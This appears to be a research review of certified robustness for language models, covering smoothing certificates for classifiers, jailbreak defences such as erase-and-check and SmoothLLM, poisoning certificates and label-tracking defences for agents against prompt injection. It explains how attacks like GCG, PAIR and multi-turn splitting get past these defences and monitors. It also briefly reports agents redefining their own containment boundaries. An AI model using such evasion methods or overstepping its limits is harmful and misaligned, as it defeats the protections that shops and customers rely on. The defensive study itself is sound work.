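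Sometimes the vote is too close to support any guarantee. *CluCERT*, a method for large language models, abstains when a statistical test can't rule out a tie between the two leading labels. The shop could pass these reviews to an employee, but a rival could then waste the employee's time by sending borderline reviews.

The guarantee applies to the voting system, not to the model inside it. If the shop certified its test reviews by voting but labelled incoming messages with a single call to the same model, the certificates would not apply to those messages. Even with voting, the certificates are about the label that would win if every possible copy voted. If an attack left the correct label with 51.6% of all possible votes, a vote among 1,000 sampled copies would still give the wrong label about 15% of the time. Sampling more copies or abstaining on close votes reduces this risk.

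### Random synonyms

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) replaces words instead of hiding them. Each word has a set of up to 100 similar words, and each copy replaces every word with one drawn at random from its set. If "dull" and "drab" have the same set, a review with either word produces the same mixture of copies, so swapping one for the other doesn't shift the vote. If the two sets share a fraction q of their words, the swap can shift up to 1 − q of the vote.

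For several words the fractions multiply. With two labels, the condition for a certificate is

$$p - (1 - q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n) > \frac{1}{2}.$$

With ten replaceable words and 98% overlap, about 18% of the vote is at risk. With 90% overlap, the figure rises to 65% and no certificate is possible. The method therefore depends on nearly complete overlap, which is common because all the words in a small group of linked synonyms get the same set.

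The certificate holds even if the attacker replaces every word in the review with a listed synonym. On IMDB, BERT reached 87.35% certified accuracy. An ordinary BERT model had 91% accuracy on unaltered reviews and 20.1% under the TextFooler attack.

Most of this improvement comes from being able to use BERT. With a small convolutional network, SAFER certified 81.16% of the reviews, compared with 79.74% for bound propagation on the same synonym lists. Jia and colleagues had certified fewer reviews (74.2%) with bound propagation, probably in part because they used different word lists. On a collection of Amazon reviews, SAFER certified only 24.92%, compared with 14.00% for bound propagation.

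The size of the sets involves a compromise, as these results for the convolutional network on IMDB show.

| Maximum words per set | Accuracy on unaltered reviews | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% |
| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% |

Small word sets overlap too little to certify many reviews. Very large sets overlap almost completely, but they probably mix words with quite different meanings, and the classifier becomes less accurate at identifying sentiment.

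Ye and colleagues also prove that their bound is the best possible from the vote shares alone. For any vote shares, they can construct a model for which the worst attack shifts the vote by the full amount the bound allows. A particular model may be much more robust than the bound implies, but showing this would require information about the model's internals, which smoothing does not use.

### Random deletions

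Inserting a single word into a review takes it outside a masking or synonym certificate. CERT-ED covers insertions by deleting words from the copies instead of leaving blanks, so that texts of different lengths can produce identical copies. If the program deletes each word with probability ρ, then r changed words all disappear with probability ρ<sup>r</sup>. With two labels, a certificate covers any mixture of r insertions, deletions and substitutions when

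$$p - (1 - \rho^r) \ge \frac{1}{2}.$$

The table shows Huang and colleagues' results for RoBERTa on IMDB, whose reviews average 231 words. The fourth column gives the largest radius that the formula allows when every sampled copy votes the same way.

| Share of words deleted | Words left in an average review | Accuracy on unaltered reviews | Largest possible radius | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
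| 50% | 116 | 94.34% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 69 | 93.00% | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 46 | 89.60% | 3 | 1 |
| 90% | 23 | 88.26% | 6 | 2 |
| 95% | 12 | 85.58% | 13 | 3 |
| 99% | 2 | 68.02% | 68 | 6 |

Raising the deletion rate from 50% to 95% lowers accuracy by almost nine points and increases the radius by three words. At 99%, the formula would allow a radius of 68 words, but the two words left are seldom enough to produce a large majority.

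Spam detection is much easier. At 95% deletion, the spam classifier was still 97.81% accurate, almost the same as with no deletion, and its median radius was ten words. A spam message probably contains many signs that it is spam, whereas the sentiment of a review may depend on a few words.

Single sentences are the hardest case. When Zeng and colleagues hid 90% of the words in SST-2 sentences, leaving about two words in a typical sentence, accuracy fell to 49.6%, no better than guessing. The 20-word complaint was also cut to about two words, so assuming a vote share of 0.80 for it was optimistic.

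In November 2025 the same group published *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025), which deletes a larger share of the words in longer texts. With a minimum deletion rate of 90%, it keeps about 23 words of any IMDB review of average length or longer, so a 1,000-word review loses almost 98% of its words. The average radius rose from 2.35 to 2.86 words, and accuracy stayed at about 88%. With a minimum rate of 95%, the average radius was 4.26 words and accuracy was 85.25%.

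The abstract reports an improvement of "up to 30 orders of magnitude" in the number of altered texts that a typical certificate covers, which refers to the results on spam and unreliable news. On IMDB, the number roughly doubled, from about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> to 6 × 10<sup>14</sup>.

Each certificate takes 5,000 model calls, with 1,000 used to choose the label and 4,000 to estimate the vote. If the two batches disagree about the label, the radius is zero. Certifying an IMDB review takes about 2.9 seconds on one data-centre graphics processor. If the shop received 10,000 messages of that length a day, it would need 50 million calls and about eight hours of processing. RoBERTa is small by current standards, and a large language model would need far more computation per call.

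### A model that the defender cannot retrain

The methods so far train the classifier on altered copies, because an ordinary classifier does badly on texts with most of the words missing. A shop that reaches a model through an online service may not be able to train the model this way. CluCERT tries to make the copies readable instead, and its tests used ChatGPT-3.5 without retraining it.

A language model first ranks the words of the text by importance, and the program keeps only the top ones. It then makes 1,000 copies, replacing randomly chosen words with synonyms, discards copies whose meaning seems to have changed, and has the model label the rest. The average radius was 1.58 words on SST-2 and 3.51 on AG News. Without the discarding step, the radii were only slightly smaller, at 1.51 and 3.38. Taking the synonyms mainly from a dictionary rather than from a language model made the procedure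 about 6.8 times faster than an earlier method.

These radii apply to the shortened text, not to the text that a customer sends. One changed word in the original could alter the ranking and so change several of the words that remain. The proof also assumes that two copies are identical whenever they hide the changed words, but CluCERT fills each gap with a synonym of the hidden word. If an attacker changes "dull" to "brilliant", the synonyms change too, and the copies can differ even where neither word appears. The method also replaces a worst-case quantity with the vote share, as Zeng and colleagues did.

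The figures are still some evidence of how stable the votes are. In a separate test with the open model Vicuna, the TextBugger attack succeeded on 41.3% of SST-2 sentences when CluCERT was the defense and 52.3% when masking was.

The paper also reports an average radius of 1.16 words on school mathematics problems. The paper's definition allows any change to a word, including "three" to "four". A valid certificate would therefore guarantee the same answer to both versions of a problem, and that answer would usually be wrong for one of them.

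### Why a few words do not cover a paraphrase

The three methods protect against different attackers, so their scores don't rank them.

| | SAFER | AdaptDel, 90% minimum deletion | CluCERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Listed synonyms only | Any insertions, deletions and substitutions | Any substitutions in the shortened text |
| Dataset and model | IMDB, BERT | IMDB, RoBERTa | SST-2, ChatGPT-3.5 |
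| Certified accuracy | 87.35% | At least 50% for two edits | Published only as a curve |
| Radius | Every word in the review | 2.86 words on average | 1.58 words on average, but the proof has gaps |
| Cost per text | Repeated calls to BERT | 5,000 calls, about 2.9 seconds | 1,000 copies, plus calls to shorten the text |

Paraphrasing a single sentence can exceed AdaptDel's radius. Changing "I thought the acting was dreadful" to "I thought nobody in the cast could act" takes five edits, which is more than the average certificate covers for a whole review. SAFER doesn't cover this paraphrase either, because a list of synonyms for single words can't produce the new sentence.

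Some small edits, however, should change the label. Inserting "not" into "I would recommend this film" is one edit, so a certificate for one edit guarantees the same label with and without it. In a long review that may be harmless, because the other sentences still make the opinion clear. If the sentence is the whole review, a classifier that labels both versions correctly cannot have such a certificate for either. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only a "syntactic surrogate" for meaning.

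Ordinary attacks also make changes well beyond these radii. In Jin and colleagues' test on IMDB, TextFooler changed about 6% of the words, or roughly 13 words in an average review. Against CERT-ED with 90% deletion, TextFooler reduced accuracy from 87.9% to 54.0%. RoBERTa without the defence fell to 8.0%, so CERT-ED helped considerably, but the attack still fooled it on about a third of the reviews.

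Even the 54.0% may be too favourable. The researchers counted an attack as a failure if it had not succeeded within ten minutes, and voting makes the search harder for attack programs that follow small changes in the model's confidence. On AG News, Zeng and colleagues' masked classifier kept 55.1% accuracy under the TextFooler attack when it counted votes, but only 42.7% when it averaged the model's raw scores.

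An attacker could also add an instruction to give a particular label. A ten-word instruction counts as ten insertions, more than three times AdaptDel's average radius on IMDB.

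## Do the guarantees extend to chatbots and other systems that write free text?

A certificate for the shop's classifier guarantees that a label stays the same. A language model that writes replies to the shop's customers produces no label, and guaranteeing identical wording would be of little use. "Your parcel will arrive on Tuesday" and "Expect it on Tuesday" are equally good replies, but changing one word of "We can't refund this order" can turn it into a promise of a refund. A certificate for free text therefore needs some other property to protect, and a judge to decide whether a text has it.

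*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* describes three ways to extend the guarantees to systems that write free text. The simplest is to certify a detector, a model that flags harmful requests, because this is again a classification problem. A defender could also certify that the chatbot never begins its answer with "Sure", an opening that many automatic attacks try to force, but this wouldn't stop attacks with a different aim. The most useful guarantee would cover the answer itself. A judge would mark each answer as safe or unsafe, and the proof would show that the chance of a safe answer stays above some threshold. Any mistakes by the judge would carry over to the guarantee. According to the paper, this third option is likely to be difficult in practice, and the paper certifies only detectors.

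### Erasing the attacker's text

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, certify a detector with a method called erase-and-check. Suppose a user asks the shop's chatbot for a threatening letter and adds six nonsense tokens at the end that make the request look harmless to a safety filter. Erase-and-check runs the filter on the whole message, then on the message without its last token, then without its last two, and so on, up to d deletions. It flags the message if the filter flags any version. If d is at least six, one version is the plain request, so the message is flagged as long as the filter recognises that request as harmful.

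Let H(P) be 1 if the filter flags a request P and 0 if it does not, and let EC be the same for erase-and-check. Averaged over a collection of harmful requests, the theorem is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{EC}(P + A)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[H(P)\big] \quad \text{for every added text } A \text{ of at most } d \text{ tokens}.$$

To find the certified accuracy, a tester only has to run the filter on plain harmful requests, without any attacks. With Meta's Llama 2 as the filter, it was 92% on the 520 requests in AdvBench, a standard collection. With DistilBERT, a much smaller model that the researchers trained for this task, it was 99%, according to *Breaking the Assumptions*, an audit of jailbreak defences by Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026). The current version of Kumar and colleagues' paper reports 100%, but on only 120 requests. By the rule of three, the filter could still miss about 2.5%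 of similar requests.

The erasing makes a large difference. When Kumar and colleagues attacked the DistilBERT filter without it, 12 added tokens made the filter miss every harmful request.

The guarantee brings more false alarms and requires more computation. A harmless message passes only if the filter clears every version of it. With up to 20 tokens erased, erase-and-check still passed 97% of harmless messages with Llama 2 as the filter and 98% with DistilBERT. But if the attacker can scatter tokens through the message, the method has to try every combination of deletions. A 100-token message has 166,750 versions with one to three tokens missing, and more than a billion with up to six missing. Even on the short messages in the tests, guarding against six scattered tokens took DistilBERT 28 seconds per message.

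The theorem covers only added text. If the attacker rewords the request, the message no longer contains the original, and the guarantee depends on whether the filter recognises the new wording. The guarantee also doesn't stop an attacker from getting a harmless message flagged. Someone who plants text in a document that another person's assistant reads might want that result. Kumar and colleagues consider such an attack pointless because users don't want their own requests refused, which is reasonable only when the attacker is the chatbot's own user.

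### Scrambling the attacker's text

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) uses voting to protect the chatbot's answer. The defence makes N copies of a prompt, randomly replaces a fixed share of the characters in each, and has the chatbot answer every copy. A judge decides which answers are jailbreaks. The defence then picks one answer at random from the majority group, or from the safe answers if there is a tie.

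Robey and colleagues designed their defense, SmoothLLM, for attacks like GCG, a program that searches for a string of characters to add to a harmful request. These strings are fragile, and changing a tenth of their characters usually makes the attack fail. The researchers call an added string k-unstable if the attack fails whenever at least k of its characters change and works whenever fewer do.

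Suppose the whole prompt has m characters, the added string has s of them, and the defence replaces M characters at random. The chance that one copy disables the attack is

$$\alpha = \sum_{i=k}^{\min(M,s)} \binom{s}{i}\binom{m-s}{M-i} \Big/ \binom{m}{M},$$

apart from a small correction for replacements that happen to match the original character. (The paper prints M instead of s in the first binomial.) The chance that the vote stops the attack is then

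$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\,\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

Voting makes the more likely outcome for a single copy even more likely. Ten copies stop the attack 95% of the time if each has a 70% chance of disabling it, but only 15% of the time if each has a 30% chance, which is worse than using a single copy.

The guarantee is therefore very sensitive to k. In the paper's experiments on Llama 2, the average prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the added string, so replacing 10% of the characters changes about 16. If k is 8, α is about 0.79 and ten copies stop the attack about 99% of the time. Raising k to 12 lowers α to about 0.09, and ten copies then stop the attack only roughly 0.1% of the time.

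This guarantee is much weaker than the voting certificates for classifiers, which cover every change up to a certain size, whatever the attacker writes. Here k describes the attacker's own text, so the guarantee no longer applies if the attacker finds a slightly more robust string.

In practice, random replacement with more than six copies reduced GCG's success rate from 98% to below 1% on the open model Vicuna, and from 51% to below 1% on Llama 2. The defence only halved the success rate of PAIR on Vicuna and GPT-4. In PAIR, a second language model keeps rewriting the request in ordinary English. The noise also made the chatbot less useful. Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3% with 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed.

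### Replacing the condition with a measured one

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested whether attack strings are k-unstable, meaning that they fail whenever at least k characters are changed. On Llama 2 and Vicuna, the attack success rate fell roughly exponentially as more characters were changed and levelled off slightly above zero, rather than dropping to zero at some value of k.

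They therefore replace the condition with a weaker one. A string is (k, ε)-unstable if, once at least k of its characters have changed, the attack succeeds with probability at most ε. The chance that one copy disables the attack is then at least (1 − ε) times the sum in the formula for α.

In their worked example, a company wants to stop at least 95% of GCG attacks on Llama 2 and sets ε at 0.05. The measured success rate after k changes is about

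$$0.292\,e^{-0.376k} + 0.013,$$

which falls below 0.05 at k = 6. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character added string, they recommend ten copies. By their own formula two would be enough, because each copy disables the attack at least 93% of the time and a tie counts as safe. Ten copies would give more than 99.99%.

That last figure is too good to trust, because the measured curve is an average over many strings. If that average came from 5% of the strings always working, extra copies wouldn't help against them, and the defence would never stop more than 95% of attacks. The curve never falls below 1.3%, which suggests that some strings may always work.

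The new condition is more realistic for strings similar to those measured. It doesn't cover an attacker who looks for more robust strings. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume that the attacker does not adapt to the defence. They tested only models with 7 billion parameters and left changes of meaning to future work.

### Scrambling and then repairing

SmoothLLM makes a chatbot less useful partly because the chatbot may misunderstand scrambled text. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) adds a repair step. After randomly changing characters or words in each copy of the prompt, the method corrects the spelling, paraphrases, translates or otherwise rewrites the copy before the chatbot answers it.

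Their theorem applies to any defence that votes over independent copies. If each copy leads to a refusal with probability α, the vote refuses with probability at least 1 − ε whenever

$$\alpha \ge \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\epsilon)}{2N}}.$$

With ten copies and ε = 0.05, the paper's bound requires α to be at least 0.89. The paper calls this bound tight, but the exact voting formula requires only about 0.70.

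Neither formula determines when α will be high enough, so a defender has to measure α for each kind of attack. Lin and colleagues try to derive it from the amount of scrambling by assuming that α rises at least in proportion to that amount. They call the rate of increase a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant only limits how fast a quantity can change, so it can't guarantee that α rises.

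The table shows their results for Vicuna. GCG adds nonsense strings, while PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo, which combines different jailbreak strategies, mostly write fluent prompts. The last column shows the share of ordinary test instructions the chatbot carried out correctly.

| Defence | GCG success rate | PAIR success rate | AutoDAN-Turbo success rate | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98% | 80% | 38.1% |
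| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 52% | 19.8% |
| Erase-and-check | 0% | 6% | 37% | 19.3% |
| Disrupt-and-rectify | 0% | 20% | 38% | 36.7% |

The repair step helps. Disrupt-and-rectify blocked more attacks than SmoothLLM and left the chatbot almost as useful as before. PAIR's success rate rose only from 20% to 22% when the researchers let it attack the defended chatbot directly.

But AutoDAN-Turbo still succeeded 38% of the time on Vicuna, 38% on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and 31% on GPT-3.5. If every prompt had met the theorem's condition for ε = 0.05, the rate could not have been much above 5%. At least a third of the prompts on Vicuna must have failed the condition, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover them.

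Erase-and-check did surprisingly well against PAIR, even though its theorem doesn't cover reworded requests. The protection must have come from the filter's ability to detect harmful requests in fluent English. But erase-and-check also halved the share of ordinary instructions that the chatbot followed.

### Guarantees that do not depend on the attack being fragile

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* applies the voting certificates for classifiers to safety detectors. The votes come from running the detector on copies of a request in which tokens are randomly hidden or replaced. The proof shows that the detector would still flag the request after any change to a certain number of tokens.

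The guaranteed radii are small. A detector based on GPT-4o had an average radius of 2.02 tokens on 50 AdvBench requests. In a setting meant to imitate added text, a detector based on Llama-3-8B had an average radius of 6.41 tokens. That figure counts replacements anywhere after the request's first ten tokens, including in padding the researchers attached to the end, so it is not the length of text an attacker could add.

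Even these radii depend on an unusually sensitive detector. It flags a request if the estimated chance of an altered copy being flagged is above 0.000046, or 46 in a million. The threshold is this low because the defence seldom hides all the changed tokens at once. If it hides each token with a probability of 10%, only one copy in 1,000 hides three particular tokens. Even if the detector flags nearly every copy of the original request, the proof guarantees flags on only about 0.1% of the copies after an attacker changes those three tokens. That is enough to pass a threshold of 0.000046 but far too little for one of 0.5. When the researchers raised the threshold to 0.1 or 0.5, the average radius fell to zero in the six cases they checked.

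A detector this sensitive might flag many harmless requests. The researchers set the threshold using a collection of ordinary prompts, but they say this does not give an independent estimate of the false alarm rate. Each certificate also required a million altered copies, far more than the shop could process for every message.

A perfect detector could not do much better on such short requests. The researchers estimated that, on average, 2.12 tokens could change in each one before it might stop being harmful. For example, replacing "insulting" with "polite" makes "Write an insulting reply to this customer" harmless.

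The paper also estimates an upper bound on robustness, using a strengthened version of GCG with full access to each defence. The attack beat four defences that don't use randomness almost every time. SmoothLLM withstood 62% to 68% of the attacks, depending on the model, and defences that randomly hide or replace tokens withstood 80% to 88%. The researchers doubt that these randomised defences are as robust as the results suggest, because randomness can hinder the search for failures without removing them. The attack's success rates may also be inflated, since the scoring program counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, so even a reply saying that the question was scrambled could count as a jailbreak.

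### An audit with fluent prompts

In August 2026, Pratap and colleagues tested whether jailbreaks written in ordinary language meet the conditions that six defences depend on. They collected 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources. The prompts use techniques such as role-play and hypothetical scenarios, and their harmful intent is spread through the whole text, so no short passage contains the attack. Before looking at the results, the researchers wrote down how each defence should fail if its condition did not hold.

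They ran the defences on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Besides SmoothLLM and erase-and-check, they tested three defences with no formal guarantee against jailbreaks. Self-denoised smoothing hides 30% of the tokens and has the model fill the gaps, and semantic smoothing votes over paraphrases. Perplexity filtering looks for text to which a language model assigns low probability. The table gives the attacks' success rates.

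| Defence | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | Average of the other four models | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 56% | 0% | 13.33% |
| SmoothLLM | 38% | 49% | 1.0% | 15.17% |
| Erase-and-check | 20% | 43% | 4.0% | 13.16% |
| Self-denoised smoothing | 36% | 28% | 0% | 10.66% |
| Semantic smoothing | 32% | 62.5% | 0.4% | 16.00% |
| Perplexity filtering | 11% | 52% | 1.6% | 11.53% |

SmoothLLM did not lower the average, and erase-and-check barely changed it. With erase-and-check, the rate was 13.16% whether the method could erase 10%, 30% or 50% (about 198 tokens) of a prompt. If the attack had depended on a removable passage, erasing more of the prompt should have exposed it.

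Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without any defence, so they had no room to improve, and the overall averages obscure how the defences affected the other two. On those two, erase-and-check reduced the average success rate from 40% to 31.5%. Self-denoised smoothing halved the rate on Granite but raised it on Phi-4.

Some of these differences may be noise. Erase-and-check can only block a prompt or let it through, so it shouldn't make a model more willing to answer. Yet the success rate on DeepSeek-r1 rose from 0% to 11% under this defence. Random variation in the answers, errors by the judge, or a difference in how the researchers implemented the defence could explain the rise. With an unexplained change that large, it is hard to be sure that SmoothLLM caused the 14-point rise on Phi-4. Pratap and colleagues report that rise as statistically significant (p ≈ 0.03), but it was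 one of 30 comparisons and they did not correct for that.

Another result suggests that the audit may not have tested erase-and-check as published. The published rule blocks a prompt if any erased version is flagged. In 283 of the 1,800 runs, every erased version counted as unsafe, but 91 of those runs still ended in a successful jailbreak.

A hundred prompts is a small sample, and an automatic judge scored the answers, with people checking only some of them. The prompts were public and nobody had adapted them to the defences, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often.

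These problems affect the size of the numbers more than the main argument, which follows from the theorems. Erase-and-check's guarantee covers only a recognisably harmful request with extra text attached, and a role-play prompt may contain no such request, however much of it is erased. SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes that changing a few characters disables the attack, but a story with a tenth of its letters replaced is usually still readable. If k is larger than the number of characters the defence changes, the formula gives α = 0 and the guaranteed success rate is zero. The theorems remain true, but fluent jailbreaks don't meet their conditions, so any remaining protection comes from the filter or the chatbot's own training.

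### Attacks spread over a conversation

The sixth defence in the audit watches a conversation and stops it when the evidence of an attack becomes strong enough. Let ℓ<sub>i</sub> be a score for turn i, positive if the turn looks more like part of an attack than like ordinary conversation. The monitor keeps a running total,

$$G_i = \max(0,\; G_{i-1} + \ell_i),$$

and stops the conversation when G reaches a set limit. A theorem shows that for a given rate of false alarms, this rule minimises the worst-case delay, at least approximately. Its condition is that the scores are negative on average in ordinary conversations and positive on average once an attack begins.

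Pratap and colleagues tested it with attacks that split a harmful goal into four innocent-looking turns. Of 6,000 conversations, 2,526 ended in a jailbreak. The monitor raised an alarm in only 12.1% of those, compared with 15.1% of the rest. The rule evidently missed most attacks because the scores didn't rise during them.

The monitor's original developers had not specified how to add up the evidence, and Pratap and colleagues chose this rule themselves. They also didn't run the same attacks without the monitor, so their result doesn't show how many jailbreaks the monitor prevented. DeepSeek-r1 refused all 100 single prompts, but 75.7% of the split attacks on it succeeded, so refusing single prompts is poor evidence of safety in longer conversations.

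### Certificates against poisoned training data

An attacker can also tamper with the examples that a model learns from, which is known as poisoning. In February 2026, Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, published certificates for generated text against this attack. Their method splits the training examples into separate groups, trains one model on each group, and has the models vote on every token. A changed example can affect only one model's vote. If the leading token has V<sub>1</sub> votes and the runner-up V<sub>2</sub>, no change to k examples can alter the result when

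$$V_1 - V_2 \ge 2k + 1.$$

The certificates guarantee either stability, meaning that the output stays exactly the same, or validity, meaning that the attacker can't produce a particular harmful output. Validity is often more useful, since many different wordings of an answer are harmless.

The strongest results are for an assistant that chooses which software tool to use. Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 examples among 500 copies of a model with a billion parameters. In the median case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the assistant choose a different tool. The assistant picked the correct tool only 67% of the time, so a choice that is hard to change can still be wrong. Running all 500 models on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model, although the models could run in parallel on more hardware.

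Longer text is harder to protect, because each token depends on the ones before it and a passage's guarantee is only as strong as the guarantee for its weakest token. With 20 models trained on human preferences, the best method guaranteed that about the first eight tokens would stay the same if an attacker changed one example. With nine changed examples, the guarantee covered about one token. Validity certificates covered 20 tokens or more for one changed example.

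All the models in such a vote start from the same pretrained model, so the certificates cover only the examples added after pretraining. Ghitu and Wicker also say that their method doesn't protect against attacks through the prompt.

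## What can someone deploying a language model application rely on?

The shop could use a language model as the review sorter from the earlier sections, which publishes positive reviews and sends negative ones to an employee. It could also use one as a refund agent, which reads customers' emails, looks up their orders, writes replies and can pay refunds. Both could run on the same model, but a mistake by the refund agent can cost the shop far more.

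### What a failure costs

Suppose the shop gets 1,000 reviews a day, of which 200 are complaints. If the sorter mislabels 3% of the complaints and 5% of the other reviews, it publishes six complaints unread and sends 40 harmless reviews to the employee. The employee spends perhaps 40 minutes checking those, and the shop can take down a published complaint once someone notices it.

| | Review sorter | Refund agent |
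|---|---|---|
| Most relevant published figures | Accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of text; attacks that see only the label and make few tries | Success rates of indirect prompt injection; share of tasks that protected agents complete |
| Cost of a failure | A damaging review on a product page until someone removes it | Lost money, or one customer's details in another's inbox |
| Still unknown | The error rate on the shop's own reviews; what a rival would write | How many people will attack, and how often they will succeed against this shop's software |

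Published scores mainly help the shop choose which models to try for its review sorter. The shop can measure the sorter's ordinary error rate itself by having people label a sample of its reviews.

The refund agent's losses are harder to predict. If a malicious email succeeds with probability p and gains the attacker r, n such emails cost the shop npr on average. OpenAI reports that indirect attacks on GPT-6 Sol succeed 2.87% of the time. At that rate, 1,000 emails seeking €40 each would cost the shop about €1,150. But OpenAI measured that rate in its own test environments, the attacker chooses n, and r has no upper limit unless the shop sets one.

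### Limits that hold for any email

The shop can set that limit in ordinary program code between the model and the payment system. The code could allow one refund per order, up to the price paid and only to the card used for the purchase. It could also cap automatic refunds at €500 a day. If the code is correct and the agent has no other way to pay, the agent can't refund more than €500 a day, whatever an email contains. No certificate for a language model covers every possible text in this way. The limit doesn't ensure that the people who get refunds deserve them, and an attacker could use up the day's €500 so that genuine customers have to wait for an employee.

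Limited permissions protect customers' data in a similar way. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C recommends that a model should have only a person's privileges while it processes text from that person. When the refund agent reads an email from a customer, it could look up only that customer's orders. The shop would have to confirm who sent the email, for example by requiring customers to log in.

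The agent must not be able to change these limits. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a talk by Ariel Fogel, who described attacks in which an agent's output redefined the boundaries meant to contain it. Fogel also warned that lists of approved commands sometimes made attacks easier, because the attacker needed only commands already on the list. A refund agent's list has to include refunds, so the shop also has to limit how large a refund can be and who can receive it.

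Limiting repeated tries also helps. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) report from their experience testing deployed systems with millions of users that attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even with full knowledge of the software and the model. They suggest cutting off anyone who sends several bad inputs. If tries are independent and each has the 2.87% success rate above, an attacker limited to three would succeed only 8% of the time. The shop benefits only if it notices the failed tries and the attacker can't easily open new accounts.

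### Separating the email from the choice of action

An email can still influence what the agent does below the spending cap. Several recent designs try to prevent this with two models. A planning model receives the shop's instructions but not the email, and writes a short program for handling it. Another model reads the email and returns values such as the order number, but can't use any tools. The system labels every value from the email, and anything the program calculates from it, as untrusted. The refund tool checks these labels and blocks any payment influenced by untrusted values.

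Mistakes are easy to make when tracking labels. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found a leak caused by such a mistake in CaMeL, an earlier design from Google and ETH Zurich. Suppose a program sets a public variable to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if a secret bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the change never runs, so the variable keeps its public label even though its value reveals that the balance is high.

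Their own design, LLMbda, is a small programming language for agents, with a proof that its label tracking works. Let s be a program's trusted inputs, u and u′ any two sets of untrusted inputs, and T its trusted results. For programs that always finish, the theorem says roughly that

$$\Pr[\,T = t \mid s, u\,] = \Pr[\,T = t \mid s, u'\,] \quad \text{for every } t.$$

An attacker who controls only the untrusted inputs therefore can't make any trusted result more or less likely. The theorem holds however the attack is worded, and it covers programs that a language model writes while the agent is running. Lean, a proof checker, verified the theorem for the same software that calls the model. The shop's developers still have to label every source correctly and put checks on every sensitive tool.

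The guarantee has one deliberate exception. A program may endorse an untrusted value, which means marking it as trusted. Without endorsement, an agent could never pay a bill whose amount it read from a file.

Garby and colleagues tested an agent called Randori, written in LLMbda, on the banking part of AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection. This part has 16 tasks with nine attacks on each, and they ran every combination three times. In 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack needs a tool that the plan for the task would not normally use. The last column of the table below covers the other 47.

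| Agent | Model | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Harder attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 65.0% | 139 of 141 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 59.5% | 141 of 141 |
| Randori, no endorsement | MiMo-v2.5 | 54.2% | 56.2% | 141 of 141 |
| CaMeL, label checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 72.2% | 138 of 141 |
| CaMeL, label checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 41.5% | 141 of 141 |

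With MiMo-v2.5, Randori's task completion rate was about six points lower than that of CaMeL without its checks, and far higher than that of CaMeL with them. The margins of error are around 20 points, so the six-point difference could be chance. Part of Randori's advantage over CaMeL with all its checks comes from endorsement.

In the paper's main result, Randori resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. This is weak evidence for the label checks, because the standard attacks rarely beat the two-model arrangement even without them. With its checks off, CaMeL resisted attack in 378 of 382 completed runs with MiMo-v2.5. The proof is a much better reason than this test to trust the checks.

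In both successful attacks on Randori, the user had asked it to read a file and pay as the file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file. A refund email poses the same problem, since the shop wants the customer's complaint to influence the payment. The agent can't decide refunds if it never endorses anything from an email, but endorsing the whole email lets an attacker choose the payment.

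Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, suggest a compromise in which the model that reads untrusted text may return only a yes or no, or one option from a short list. The refund agent could take the reason for the refund from the email, limited to "damaged", "late", "wrong item" or "other", and take the amount and the card from the order database. A prompt injection could then only choose one of the four reasons. Anyone can do the same by falsely writing that a parcel arrived broken, so the shop is left with ordinary refund fraud, which it can fight by asking for photographs or returned goods.

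Costa and colleagues tested their own agent, FIDES, without these restricted answers. They reported that its policy checks reduced successful injections from 152 for an unprotected GPT-4o agent to none. However, they had labelled a data field as untrusted only if at least one of the test's attacks used it. A real shop doesn't have a list of future attacks, so it would need to distrust everything customers can write. FIDES completed 52.5% of the banking tasks, compared with 98.8% for the unprotected agent.

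### When to ask a person

The shop could require an employee to approve every refund, but people who see too many requests start approving them without reading. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) measures how far label checks can reduce these requests. The tests used OpenAI's o3-mini model on the four parts of AgentDojo. An agent that asked before every consequential action completed 24.3% of the tasks without needing approval. FIDES, which asks only when an action fails a label check, completed 50.1%. Prudentia, the paper's own agent, completed 59.1% because it takes the rules into account when planning.

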